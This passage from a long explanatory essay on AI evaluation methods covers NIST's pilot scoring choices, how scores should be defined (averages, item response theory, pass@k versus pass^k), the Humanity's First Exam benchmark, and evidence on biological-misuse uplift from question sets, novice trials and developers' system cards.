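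The construct NIST measured was whether the application was "valid and reliable", and it defined validity as how well the output met the requirements of its intended use. NIST matched the annotation and questionnaire items to this construct, a step it calls a "crosswalk", after testing was over. Five of the field questionnaire's 13 rating questions count toward the published scores. They covered whether the information was helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying, and whether it conflicted with the user's needs. The scores leave out whether users felt they could rely on the application and how likely they were to cook the meal. NIST may have had good reasons for this, since users may feel they can rely on an application that is not reliable. But if NIST had matched the items before testing, readers would know that the answers could not have influenced which items counted.

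The program converts each item to a risk score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and combines the scores in a scoring tree. In the published examples, it averages the annotators' items and takes the questionnaire's median. For the meal planner's field test, these were 3.56 and 2.03, which average to 2.80. The total is the highest of the scores from the three kinds of testing.

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
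|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (preset prompts) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Published total (highest)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
| Average of the three, for comparison | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. For the meal planner, taking the highest score gives a total of 6.30, while averaging would give 4.16. The highest score suits an official who wants a warning whenever any kind of testing finds a problem. A company that wants to know how the planner serves ordinary users would learn more from the field score of 2.80. The 6.30 comes entirely from eight prompts about one barbecue, with no real user involved, so a reader who sees only the total could easily misunderstand it.

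Less visible choices about averaging also change the scores. For the television guide, the median of the five questionnaire items was 5.00, but their mean was 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the field score would have been about 3.46, and the total would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55 and come from red teaming instead of field testing. The annotators' averages also give every item equal weight, although the pilot collected 964 annotations on risk assessment and only 65 on content quality. In the meal planner's field test, one content item scored 7.42, and without it the annotators' average would have been 2.92 instead of 3.56.

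NIST plans to match items to constructs while it designs the items, and to explore weighting items differently. This suggests that its staff see value in making these decisions earlier. However, no second team in the pilot did the matching first, so we can't know how different the items or the scores would have been. The pilot was partly meant to try out the method, and evaluators can reasonably leave more undecided in a pilot than in a test that determines whether an application is released.

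### How a stated goal can fail

A goal such as "evaluate safety" is too vague to rule out any measure. An evaluator can check a goal for this problem by asking which available measures it would exclude.

Even when an evaluation states its goal specifically, the task may differ greatly from that goal. NIST's instructions to its red teamers explain that television spoilers stand in for private, proprietary and dangerous information. The substitution spares testers from handling real secrets. But an application might reveal the ending of a sitcom because its developers never thought spoilers important, and still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. Stating the link lets readers question it, but someone still has to collect evidence that applications that withhold spoilers also tend to withhold sensitive information.

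Evaluators can also write the goal after seeing the results. A team that finds its model does well on arithmetic problems could then claim it had set out to measure mathematical reasoning. That statement would look the same as one written before the tests, so its date matters. Publishing the plan before testing, as the health service did with its weights, makes this easier to detect, but evaluators may already know from earlier tests which measures favor a model.

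The opposite mistake is to fix the goal too early. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on product innovation decisions in which some managers worked under a more flexible system of performance measures. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing more and when money spent on one investment was not available for another. AI evaluators often work in such conditions. According to the guidelines on randomized trials, AI tools can change the nature of the task people are doing. If the software company's engineers stopped checking each repair, a plan to measure how quickly they could check repairs would no longer fit the decision.

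Evaluators can keep some of this flexibility without retroactively changing what they set out to measure. They can explore one set of data, write down the construct and the scoring rule, and then apply both to new data. For example, NIST could use the pilot's 508 dialogues to decide which questions count and how to combine them, then score new dialogues under those rules. If the rules later have to change, evaluators can report scores under both versions, as the health service does with its weights.

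## Deciding what a score should mean

The software company's model repaired 120 of 200 bugs, a score of 60%. As with the Princeton researchers' two agents, that score alone doesn't show whether the model would fail on the same bugs every time or on different ones. Before evaluators choose a scoring rule, they have to decide what a higher score should mean.

Deciding what a score should mean is easier for systems with one job. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, give the example of a program that detects a rare disease. A good program finds the disease in people who have it and raises few false alarms. Accuracy would be a misleading measure of this, because if one person in 1,000 has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 99.9% of the time but finds no cases. General-purpose models have no single job. A question in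 MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score doesn't show which of them improved. Jo and Wilson argue that every benchmark score is an inference about capability. Evaluators who don't define capability still assume a definition, usually the simplest one.

### Averages, abilities and skills

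The simplest meaning is average success on a set of tasks. Classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century, treats an observed score as a true score plus a random error. The errors average zero and don't depend on the true score, so they cancel out over many repetitions. On nearly all AI benchmarks, evaluators count every question equally and report the share of correct answers. An average suits a decision about a known mix of work. If the 200 bug reports are a fair sample of the company's bugs, and the company plans to give the model every bug that comes in, the average is the number it needs. The average is much less useful if next year's bugs are harder.

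Item response theory assumes that each test-taker has an underlying ability and that questions differ in difficulty. In its basic form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*θ − *b*))

where θ is the ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if one of them succeeded on questions that separate models more sharply.

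This approach works well for comparing models that have answered different questions, because the estimate accounts for difficulty. It also allows shorter tests, because a program can pick each question based on the previous answers, as in many adaptive school exams. But evaluators first need good estimates of *a* and *b*, and the software company can't tell from an ability of 1.3 how many bugs the model will repair.

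A third option is to estimate which named skills a model has mastered. Evaluators list the skills that each question requires, so that 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. They also allow for slips, when a model has the skills but answers wrongly, and for lucky guesses. With a slip rate of 5% and a guess rate of 10%, a model with both skills would answer correctly 95% of the time, and a model that lacked either skill only 10% of the time. Other versions assume that any one of several skills is enough, or that some skills depend on others. A skill profile is useful for deciding which parts of a job to give a model. If the company's model fixes faults well but often misses them, an engineer could find the fault and leave the repair to the model.

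However, the profile depends heavily on which skills are listed. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and analyzed the same answers in several ways. In one analysis, poor results on a film-recommendation task lowered the models' scores for social reasoning. When the researchers added "world knowledge" to the list, much of the failure counted against that skill instead, and the social reasoning scores rose substantially. Averages and ability estimates mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the ability estimates separated some models that the averages could not.

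The experiment also tested an assumption that all these theories share, that errors are random noise. Language models often make systematic errors that depend on wording, settings or earlier conversation. When Jo and Wilson replaced each question's original wording with 20 variants, some scores changed by as much as 15 percentage points. On one task, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it with the variants. In a separate check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the changes were generally smaller, up to about 8 points on one of two tests. These models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But an evaluator who uses a single wording can't tell how much of a score is due to that wording.

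Developers who run a benchmark many times a day may find this more theory than they need. Jo and Wilson accept that quick, rough benchmarks are legitimate. An average is a sensible way to compare two versions of one model on the same questions, but citing that average in a press release as evidence of "reasoning" is a problem. Another objection is that a benchmark only has to predict real outcomes, such as failures after release, whether or not anyone can say what it measures. Jo and Wilson reply that prediction and interpretation complement each other. If nobody knows why a score predicts failures, it may also stop predicting them when developers change how they build models, without anyone being able to explain the change.

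### Best performance and dependable performance

Evaluators can also choose whether a score should reflect a model's best result or its reliability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains the usual measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Anthropic recommends *pass@k* for tools where one success is enough and *pass^k* for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same service every time.

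Two imaginary models show how much the choice matters. Model A always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and never gets the rest right. Model B has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each try.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on a single try | 80% | 80% |
| At least one correct try in five | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| At least three correct tries in five | 80% | 94% |
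| Five correct tries out of five | 80% | 33% |

For B, the chance of five correct tries is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance of five wrong ones is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Anthropic's guide describes pass@k approaching 100% and pass^k falling toward 0% as the number of attempts grows. This happens with B, but both of A's scores stay at 80% however many times it tries.

If the software company had tests that recognized every good repair, it should choose B and let it try up to five times. Even without such tests, it could ask B each question five times and take the most common answer, which would be right at least 94% of the time, though repetition wouldn't help A. But if each customer gets one unchecked answer, A may be the better choice, provided the company can find out which questions A gets wrong and avoid giving it those. The company could tell the models apart by running the test twice,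 since A's results would match on every question and B's on only about 68%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference directly. It takes each task's success rate *p* over repeated runs, calculates (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results across tasks. A would score 1 and B 0.36, although with only five runs per task B's estimate would average about 0.49. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the researchers wanted to separate consistency from accuracy, so the score is useful only alongside the average success rate. The paper also measures whether an agent copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do.

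*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes one theory of measurement in which numbers have to preserve a relation between the things measured, such as "is at least as capable as". A and B have no settled order of capability, because they tie on the average, B wins on best performance and A wins on dependability. This supports Perrier's argument that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it with.

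A model's best performance also depends on the prompts and software around it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that run used a proprietary harness (the software that connects a model to its task) that rival developers could not use. With the benchmark's standard harness, the model scored 62.7%.

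The higher figure suits people who are assessing misuse or otherwise need to know the upper limit of the model's ability. The lower one is better for comparing models from different developers under equal conditions. A buyer who will use neither harness needs a third test, run with the software they have.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published on November 24, shows how far average and dependable performance differ in current models. It was designed to measure the "floor" of performance on easy questions, since most benchmarks measure the "ceiling" on hard ones. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

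For Humanity's First Exam, researchers wrote new questions that each tested one basic skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain and easy for people without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. The researchers built each family of four closely related questions from one of these. The finished exam has 136 families, or 544 questions, of which 316 include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google keeps 432 of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

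Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% on the ceiling measure, which counts a success on any of four attempts. The main measure gives a model credit for a family of questions only if it answers all four versions correctly across repeated attempts. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the ceiling and floor measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

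Some of this fall follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The result is no less important to someone who needs consistency. Rojas points out that small error rates add up in work with many steps. At 97% per step, with no chance to correct a mistake, a 23-step job would fail slightly more than half the time.

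The perfect ceiling scores suggest that the best models resemble B more than A, since they can solve these problems but don't always do so. Repeating a question or allowing more reasoning might therefore help. Extra reasoning helped with text, but far less with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

The exam's results are useful evidence of whether a model is consistent on known weak points, which would matter to a company about to let the model work unsupervised. They do not show how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused failures. Their filter could also have missed questions that only other developers' models get wrong.

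### From a broad word to a definition

After choosing between average, best and dependable performance, evaluators must still decide what the model is supposed to be good at. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, use the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurately a model calculates in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its mathematics with human thinking. Wallach and colleagues note that the benchmark MATH starts from problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, so a high score means something different on each.

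Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from political science. The *background concept* is the full range of things people mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition that connects the word to things evaluators can observe. The *measurement instrument* is whatever they use to observe those things, such as instructions for graders, a scoring program or a rule for adding up the results. The *measurements* are the numbers the instrument produces.

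One of their examples is regurgitation, in which a model reproduces text from its training data. This raises privacy and copyright concerns. The background concept includes exact copies, near copies and perhaps translations, whether they appear in ordinary use or only after a deliberate attack. Evaluators might narrow it to exact copies of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in answers to ordinary requests. Their instrument could be a program that compares 10,000 answers with the training data, and the measurement might be that 12 of them contain a match.

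Every part of that definition affects the result. With a minimum of 30 tokens, the program would find at least as many matches and possibly many more. A publisher might want translations to count. A privacy regulator might care most about what a determined attacker could extract, which ordinary requests would not reveal. Outside evaluators may have no access to the training data, in which case they could check only against texts they suspect it contains, and should say that they are measuring a proxy.

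Writing the definition separately from the instrument also lets more people take part. Many people who couldn't find a questionable choice in a scoring program can read a list of what it counts. In the example of text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues imagine members of those groups pointing out that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". An engineer checking the program against the list would miss such omissions.

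Wallach and colleagues expect that evaluators will sometimes go back and revise their definition because of cost and practical difficulty. This is often reasonable, but the meaning of a word can then shift to match what is easy to measure. If a program can find only exact copies, evaluators may gradually start using "regurgitation" to mean exact copies. Keeping the earlier definition next to the new one would let readers see what the evaluation no longer covers.

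### When people disagree about the word

Some words, such as "safe", have no single correct definition. "Safe" might mean that a model refuses dangerous requests, that it doesn't delete a customer's files by mistake, or that its advice doesn't lead a sick person to stay home. People who disagree about these meanings may disagree about which harms matter most, and better measurement can't settle that disagreement. A critic could reasonably say that a precise definition only makes one group's opinion look scientific.

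Wallach and colleagues reply that any measure of a contested concept includes some meanings and excludes others. Evaluators who don't state these choices still make them, or leave them to someone else. Two well-known tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The tests' broad definitions didn't settle whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, so the workers had to rely on their own views, which may have conflicted. When evaluators state a definition, people can at least see it and dispute it if it is wrong.

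Rabanser and colleagues define "safety" precisely enough for readers to dispute the definition. They use the word narrowly, for how often an agent breaks set rules during its work and how much harm results, and they leave out deliberate attacks. Violations of low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. To get the score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. If one agent breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks and another wipes a database in 1%, both score 0.99. A reader who finds that absurd can dispute the weight for minor violations, or object to averaging at all. The researchers also worry that an average can hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

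Critics of a widely used benchmark can dispute its definition without being able to change it, and may still see its score in every new comparison years after publishing good objections. Branford and Kraft argue that such benchmarks become standards in practice, and that this rewards the well-funded companies best placed to compete on them. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a test of hateful and offensive language that relies on an automatic scoring service. It remains an accepted standard in many assessments despite known biases and other limitations.

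Evaluators can take some account of these objections by calculating results under more than one definition. Jo and Wilson recommend a similar check in their Evaluation Card, a short form on which evaluators record what a higher score should mean and which conditions they varied or held fixed. If minor violations counted as 0.1, the first agent's safety score would rise to 0.996 and the second's would stay at 0.99. A company that requires 0.98 could accept either agent under both definitions. A company that requires 0.995 would reject both agents under the original weights but accept only the first under the new ones, so it would have to decide how much a minor violation matters.

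## Choosing the kind of evidence: question sets, tasks, trials and real-world use

After evaluators decide what a higher score should mean, they have to choose what to observe. The software company could give its model a programming quiz, have it fix old bugs, ask an experienced maintainer to look for its weaknesses, compare engineers who have the model with engineers who don't, or have the model build a whole product. The quiz would take an afternoon, while comparing the engineers would take several months.

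A *question set* contains questions with short answers that a program can mark. In an *agent task*, a model works through many steps with software tools, and a program usually checks the result. In *expert probing*, often called red teaming, specialists work with a model to find abilities or faults that nobody wrote a test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes benchmarks as easy to repeat and compare across models. It describes red-team exercises as interactive attempts to draw out harmful capabilities, often by simulating an attack. An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. In an *open-world evaluation*, researchers give a model a long, loosely specified task in the real world and study a few runs closely.

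| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Cost | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether a model can give the right answer | Whether anyone could act on the answer | Often high to build, low to rerun | Hundreds or thousands of questions |
| Automatically graded agent task | Whether a model can finish well-specified work | Qualities the program doesn't check, and obstacles outside the test | Rises with the length of the task | Dozens or hundreds of tasks |
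| Expert probing | Dangers and faults nobody anticipated | How common they are, and how another model compares | Days or weeks of specialists' time | A few experts or teams |
| Uplift study | Whether access to a model changes what people achieve | Other kinds of users and later models | Up to millions of dollars | Dozens or hundreds of people |
| Open-world evaluation | Whether a model can do a long, real task at all | How often it would succeed | Often thousands of dollars per run | One or a few runs |

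Realistic evidence doesn't always cost more to produce. METR (2026), a research non-profit, puts the cost of the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices at $1.9 million. By its figures, one well-known set of biology questions, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million, and another, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), cost about $0.4 million. A developer can cheaply rerun a question set on each new model, while a new trial needs new participants. But models now often outscore experts on question sets within months, which raises the cost per year of useful results.

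### From a threshold to a set of questions

Evaluators have used several of these kinds of evidence to study much the same question about biological misuse. Some large developers have safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes two in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

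CB-1 is about what a person could achieve with a model's help. Evaluators have to decide how much help is meaningful and what to compare it with. The cheapest approach is to test what the model knows, without involving a person.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biorisk tests for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no information on whether the other developers except Meta (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run any biorisk tests.

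The question sets vary in how close they come to laboratory work. The biology section of WMDP, a common set, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find artificial errors in published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg consider VCT more informative. Its 322 questions ask how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and are meant to have answers that aren't online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts.

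Ho and Berg treat a low score on these tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk. They find a high score ambiguous, because no set of questions captures everything that can go wrong in a laboratory. The tests were therefore most useful while models scored below experts, when a developer could easily rule out a danger. Models now outscore experts on most of the tests, so the results no longer show whether the danger is real.

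Developers are still trying to bring automatically graded tests closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced the BioBasicsBench benchmark in November 2026. Its 100 tasks require agents to interpret raw experimental data, whereas earlier benchmarks used charts and images selected for scientific papers. Interpreting data is an important part of laboratory work, but the agents don't carry out the experiments.

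### Written plans and novices at a computer

The next step toward the threshold was to test what people could write with a model's help. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and compared those who used Claude Opus 4 with those who had only the internet. It applied stricter safeguards when it released the model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold then in force for helping people with basic technical training.

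The scores from that trial are hard to interpret. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic's level for significant additional risk was a fivefold increase, which Ho and Berg point out would be 125%. No model could reach that level if scores are capped at 100%. If they aren't, readers need to know how the scale works, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking criteria. Ho and Berg accept that publishing the criteria could help an attacker, but publishing the range probably wouldn't.

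In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including VCT. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.) Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each, with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

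Novices were right a little over 17% of the time with the models and about 5% without them, so their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

In one long virology task, however, the models gave no advantage. Participants with the models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which a model could otherwise have helped them find. An uplift study measures a gain over a particular baseline, so the same model will look less useful if the control group has better resources.

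The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could use them averaged 25.3%. One likely reason is that many participants didn't trust correct answers enough, since those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices outscored the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that exam online.

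### The largest laboratory trial

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran one with 153 novices, the largest randomized laboratory trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly gave 77 people access to AI models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

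Participants received objectives but no instructions. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The organizers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. They also provided versions of the models without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

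The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of those without them (6.6%).

This result does not rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but far fewer people succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times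 as many as this one had.

Intermediate steps provided more data. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The evaluators could measure the steps more precisely than the whole process, but the whole process was closer to what they wanted to know, and Active Site acknowledges that the individual tasks are less direct proxies for completing it.

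### How well one kind of evidence predicted the next

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, before the results were known, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with access to AI models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. Many of them had presumably seen how well models did on question sets. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk after learning the result.

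The computer study was also a poor guide to the laboratory outcome. Both studies gave novices several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy rose about three and a half times on the computer tasks, but completion of the core laboratory tasks did not measurably improve. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits, so comparing them can't isolate how much less the models help with laboratory work than with computer tasks.

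Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone perform a technique helped more than reading about it. But more people than expected managed to grow cells, which experts had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

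Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One step of the DNA task required people to choose the right components before doing any laboratory work, the sort of problem a model should be able to solve. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many of those 56 had asked for several components, only some of them correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, only 29 had chosen a combination and method that could work. Of these, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

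The 41% may overestimate how well the others would have done with the right components, because people who chose correctly were probably more capable in other ways too. Still, it changes what we can conclude about the barrier from the trial. Part of the failure came from wrong advice, which better models could correct, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The researchers could reinterpret the result because Active Site had kept notebooks and transcripts. They could not have distinguished the two explanations from a record of who succeeded.

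How participants used the models also mattered. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. A question set doesn't depend on participants' habits because an expert has already decided what to ask and which facts to include.

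### Principles for randomized trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles come from a standard framework for experiments in the social sciences. Each principle limits a different kind of conclusion, and the laboratory trial illustrates all five.

The first is construct validity. The trial measured finished biological products, which are much closer to the threshold than quiz answers are. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so success wouldn't show that someone could set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process.

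Internal validity concerns whether access to AI caused the difference between the groups. AI trials face some unusual threats to it, because people in the control group may secretly use a model, participants may pass on what a model told them, and developers may update a model halfway through. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted they occasionally used AI, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The group with models gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 late in the trial. The guidelines recommend fixing the model versions, which makes it clearer what the trial tested but means the models are even older by the time the results are published.

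The trial has limited external validity because most participants were undergraduates and all came from the Boston area. A determined attacker might be more skilled or persistent, and could spend longer than eight weeks. Under the guidelines, researchers should state which users, tasks and AI systems they intend a finding to cover, and treat a single trial as evidence about that combination only.

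For statistical conclusion validity, the guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Among people who attended regularly, the AI group did better at growing cells (P = 0.025), which meets the usual standard but not the stricter one. The stricter standard also requires more participants, so the trial that needed 320 people in each group would need about 540.

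A stricter significance level reduces false alarms, but a trial of the same size will then miss more real effects. This may suit a company that wants to claim its product makes workers more productive, but it suits a safety decision less well, because mistaking a dangerous model for a harmless one could be the worse error. Researchers following the guidelines are asked to report the size of an effect with its uncertainty, which partly addresses the problem because a developer can then see whether a large increase in risk is still plausible.

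The fifth principle covers transparency, repeatability and verification. Researchers should record the model version, prompts, settings and departures from the original plan, since the model may no longer be available when someone tries to repeat the study. They should also define "uplift", because organizations use the term differently. RAND, an American research institute, has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

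### What developers use now

Developers' recent system cards combine most of these kinds of evidence. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has ten headings for biological results, including part of LAB-Bench, long virology tasks, a virology uplift trial and two rounds of expert red teaming. One round was with CAISI, the US government's testing center.

Different kinds of evidence can give different impressions of the same model. According to *Section 2*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the models scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on the long virology tasks, close to the maximum. But in the uplift trial, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the automated scores would think there was little left to improve.

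Attention has moved from novices to experts. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called the second judgment "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Question sets are of little use for CB-2 because there is no answer key for research that hasn't been done yet. Anthropic therefore has teams of specialists work on a problem with the model, and graders judge their reports.

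In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The time savings are also estimates, and graders and participants may misjudge how long the work would have taken without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. Thezvi agrees, but objects that readers can't tell what result would have led to the opposite conclusion.

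A laboratory trial with experts might help, but METR expects it to be much harder to run than one with novices. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Even the novice trial took four people more than a year of full-time work.

Developers also have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, and they launched four leading models while the novice trial was running. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to interpret the quicker tests that developers run on each model. For example, if people in a trial gained little from a model with a certain VCT score, developers would have a better idea of what the same score means for the next model. This approach works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, and they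 can't take back a model once anyone can download its weights.

Decision-makers would also need to know how large an effect matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold increase in success, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This is informed opinion about an event nobody has observed in a trial, but it gives developers a specific figure to dispute before they see the next result.

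### Open-world evaluations

In all these tests and trials, the organizers controlled the tools, the time limit and the definition of success. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that such control can make a model look better or worse than it is. To turn a task into a benchmark, evaluators must specify it precisely and check the result automatically. Developers can then train models on very similar tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' ability to do ordinary work, where instructions are vague and unexpected problems come up.

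Scores can also understate what a model can do. An agent may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, even though it could do the rest of the task. When a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, evaluators can spend less on each one. The software company allows an hour per bug, so it wouldn't find out whether its model could rebuild a whole product in a week. An average over many attempts also doesn't show what a model can achieve with a generous budget and a person to help it past small obstacles.

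To explore this upper limit, Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX, in which 17 researchers plan to run a new open-world evaluation every month or two. In the first, in 2026, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were interested mainly in the steps around the programming, such as publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through a review by Apple's staff.

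The researchers spent about eight hours setting up the agent and did two practice runs without submitting anything to Apple. In the final run, the agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent checked for a decision every five minutes, which brought the total to about $1,000. A few simple changes would have made the run much cheaper, so the total is a poor estimate of what a spammer would pay per app.

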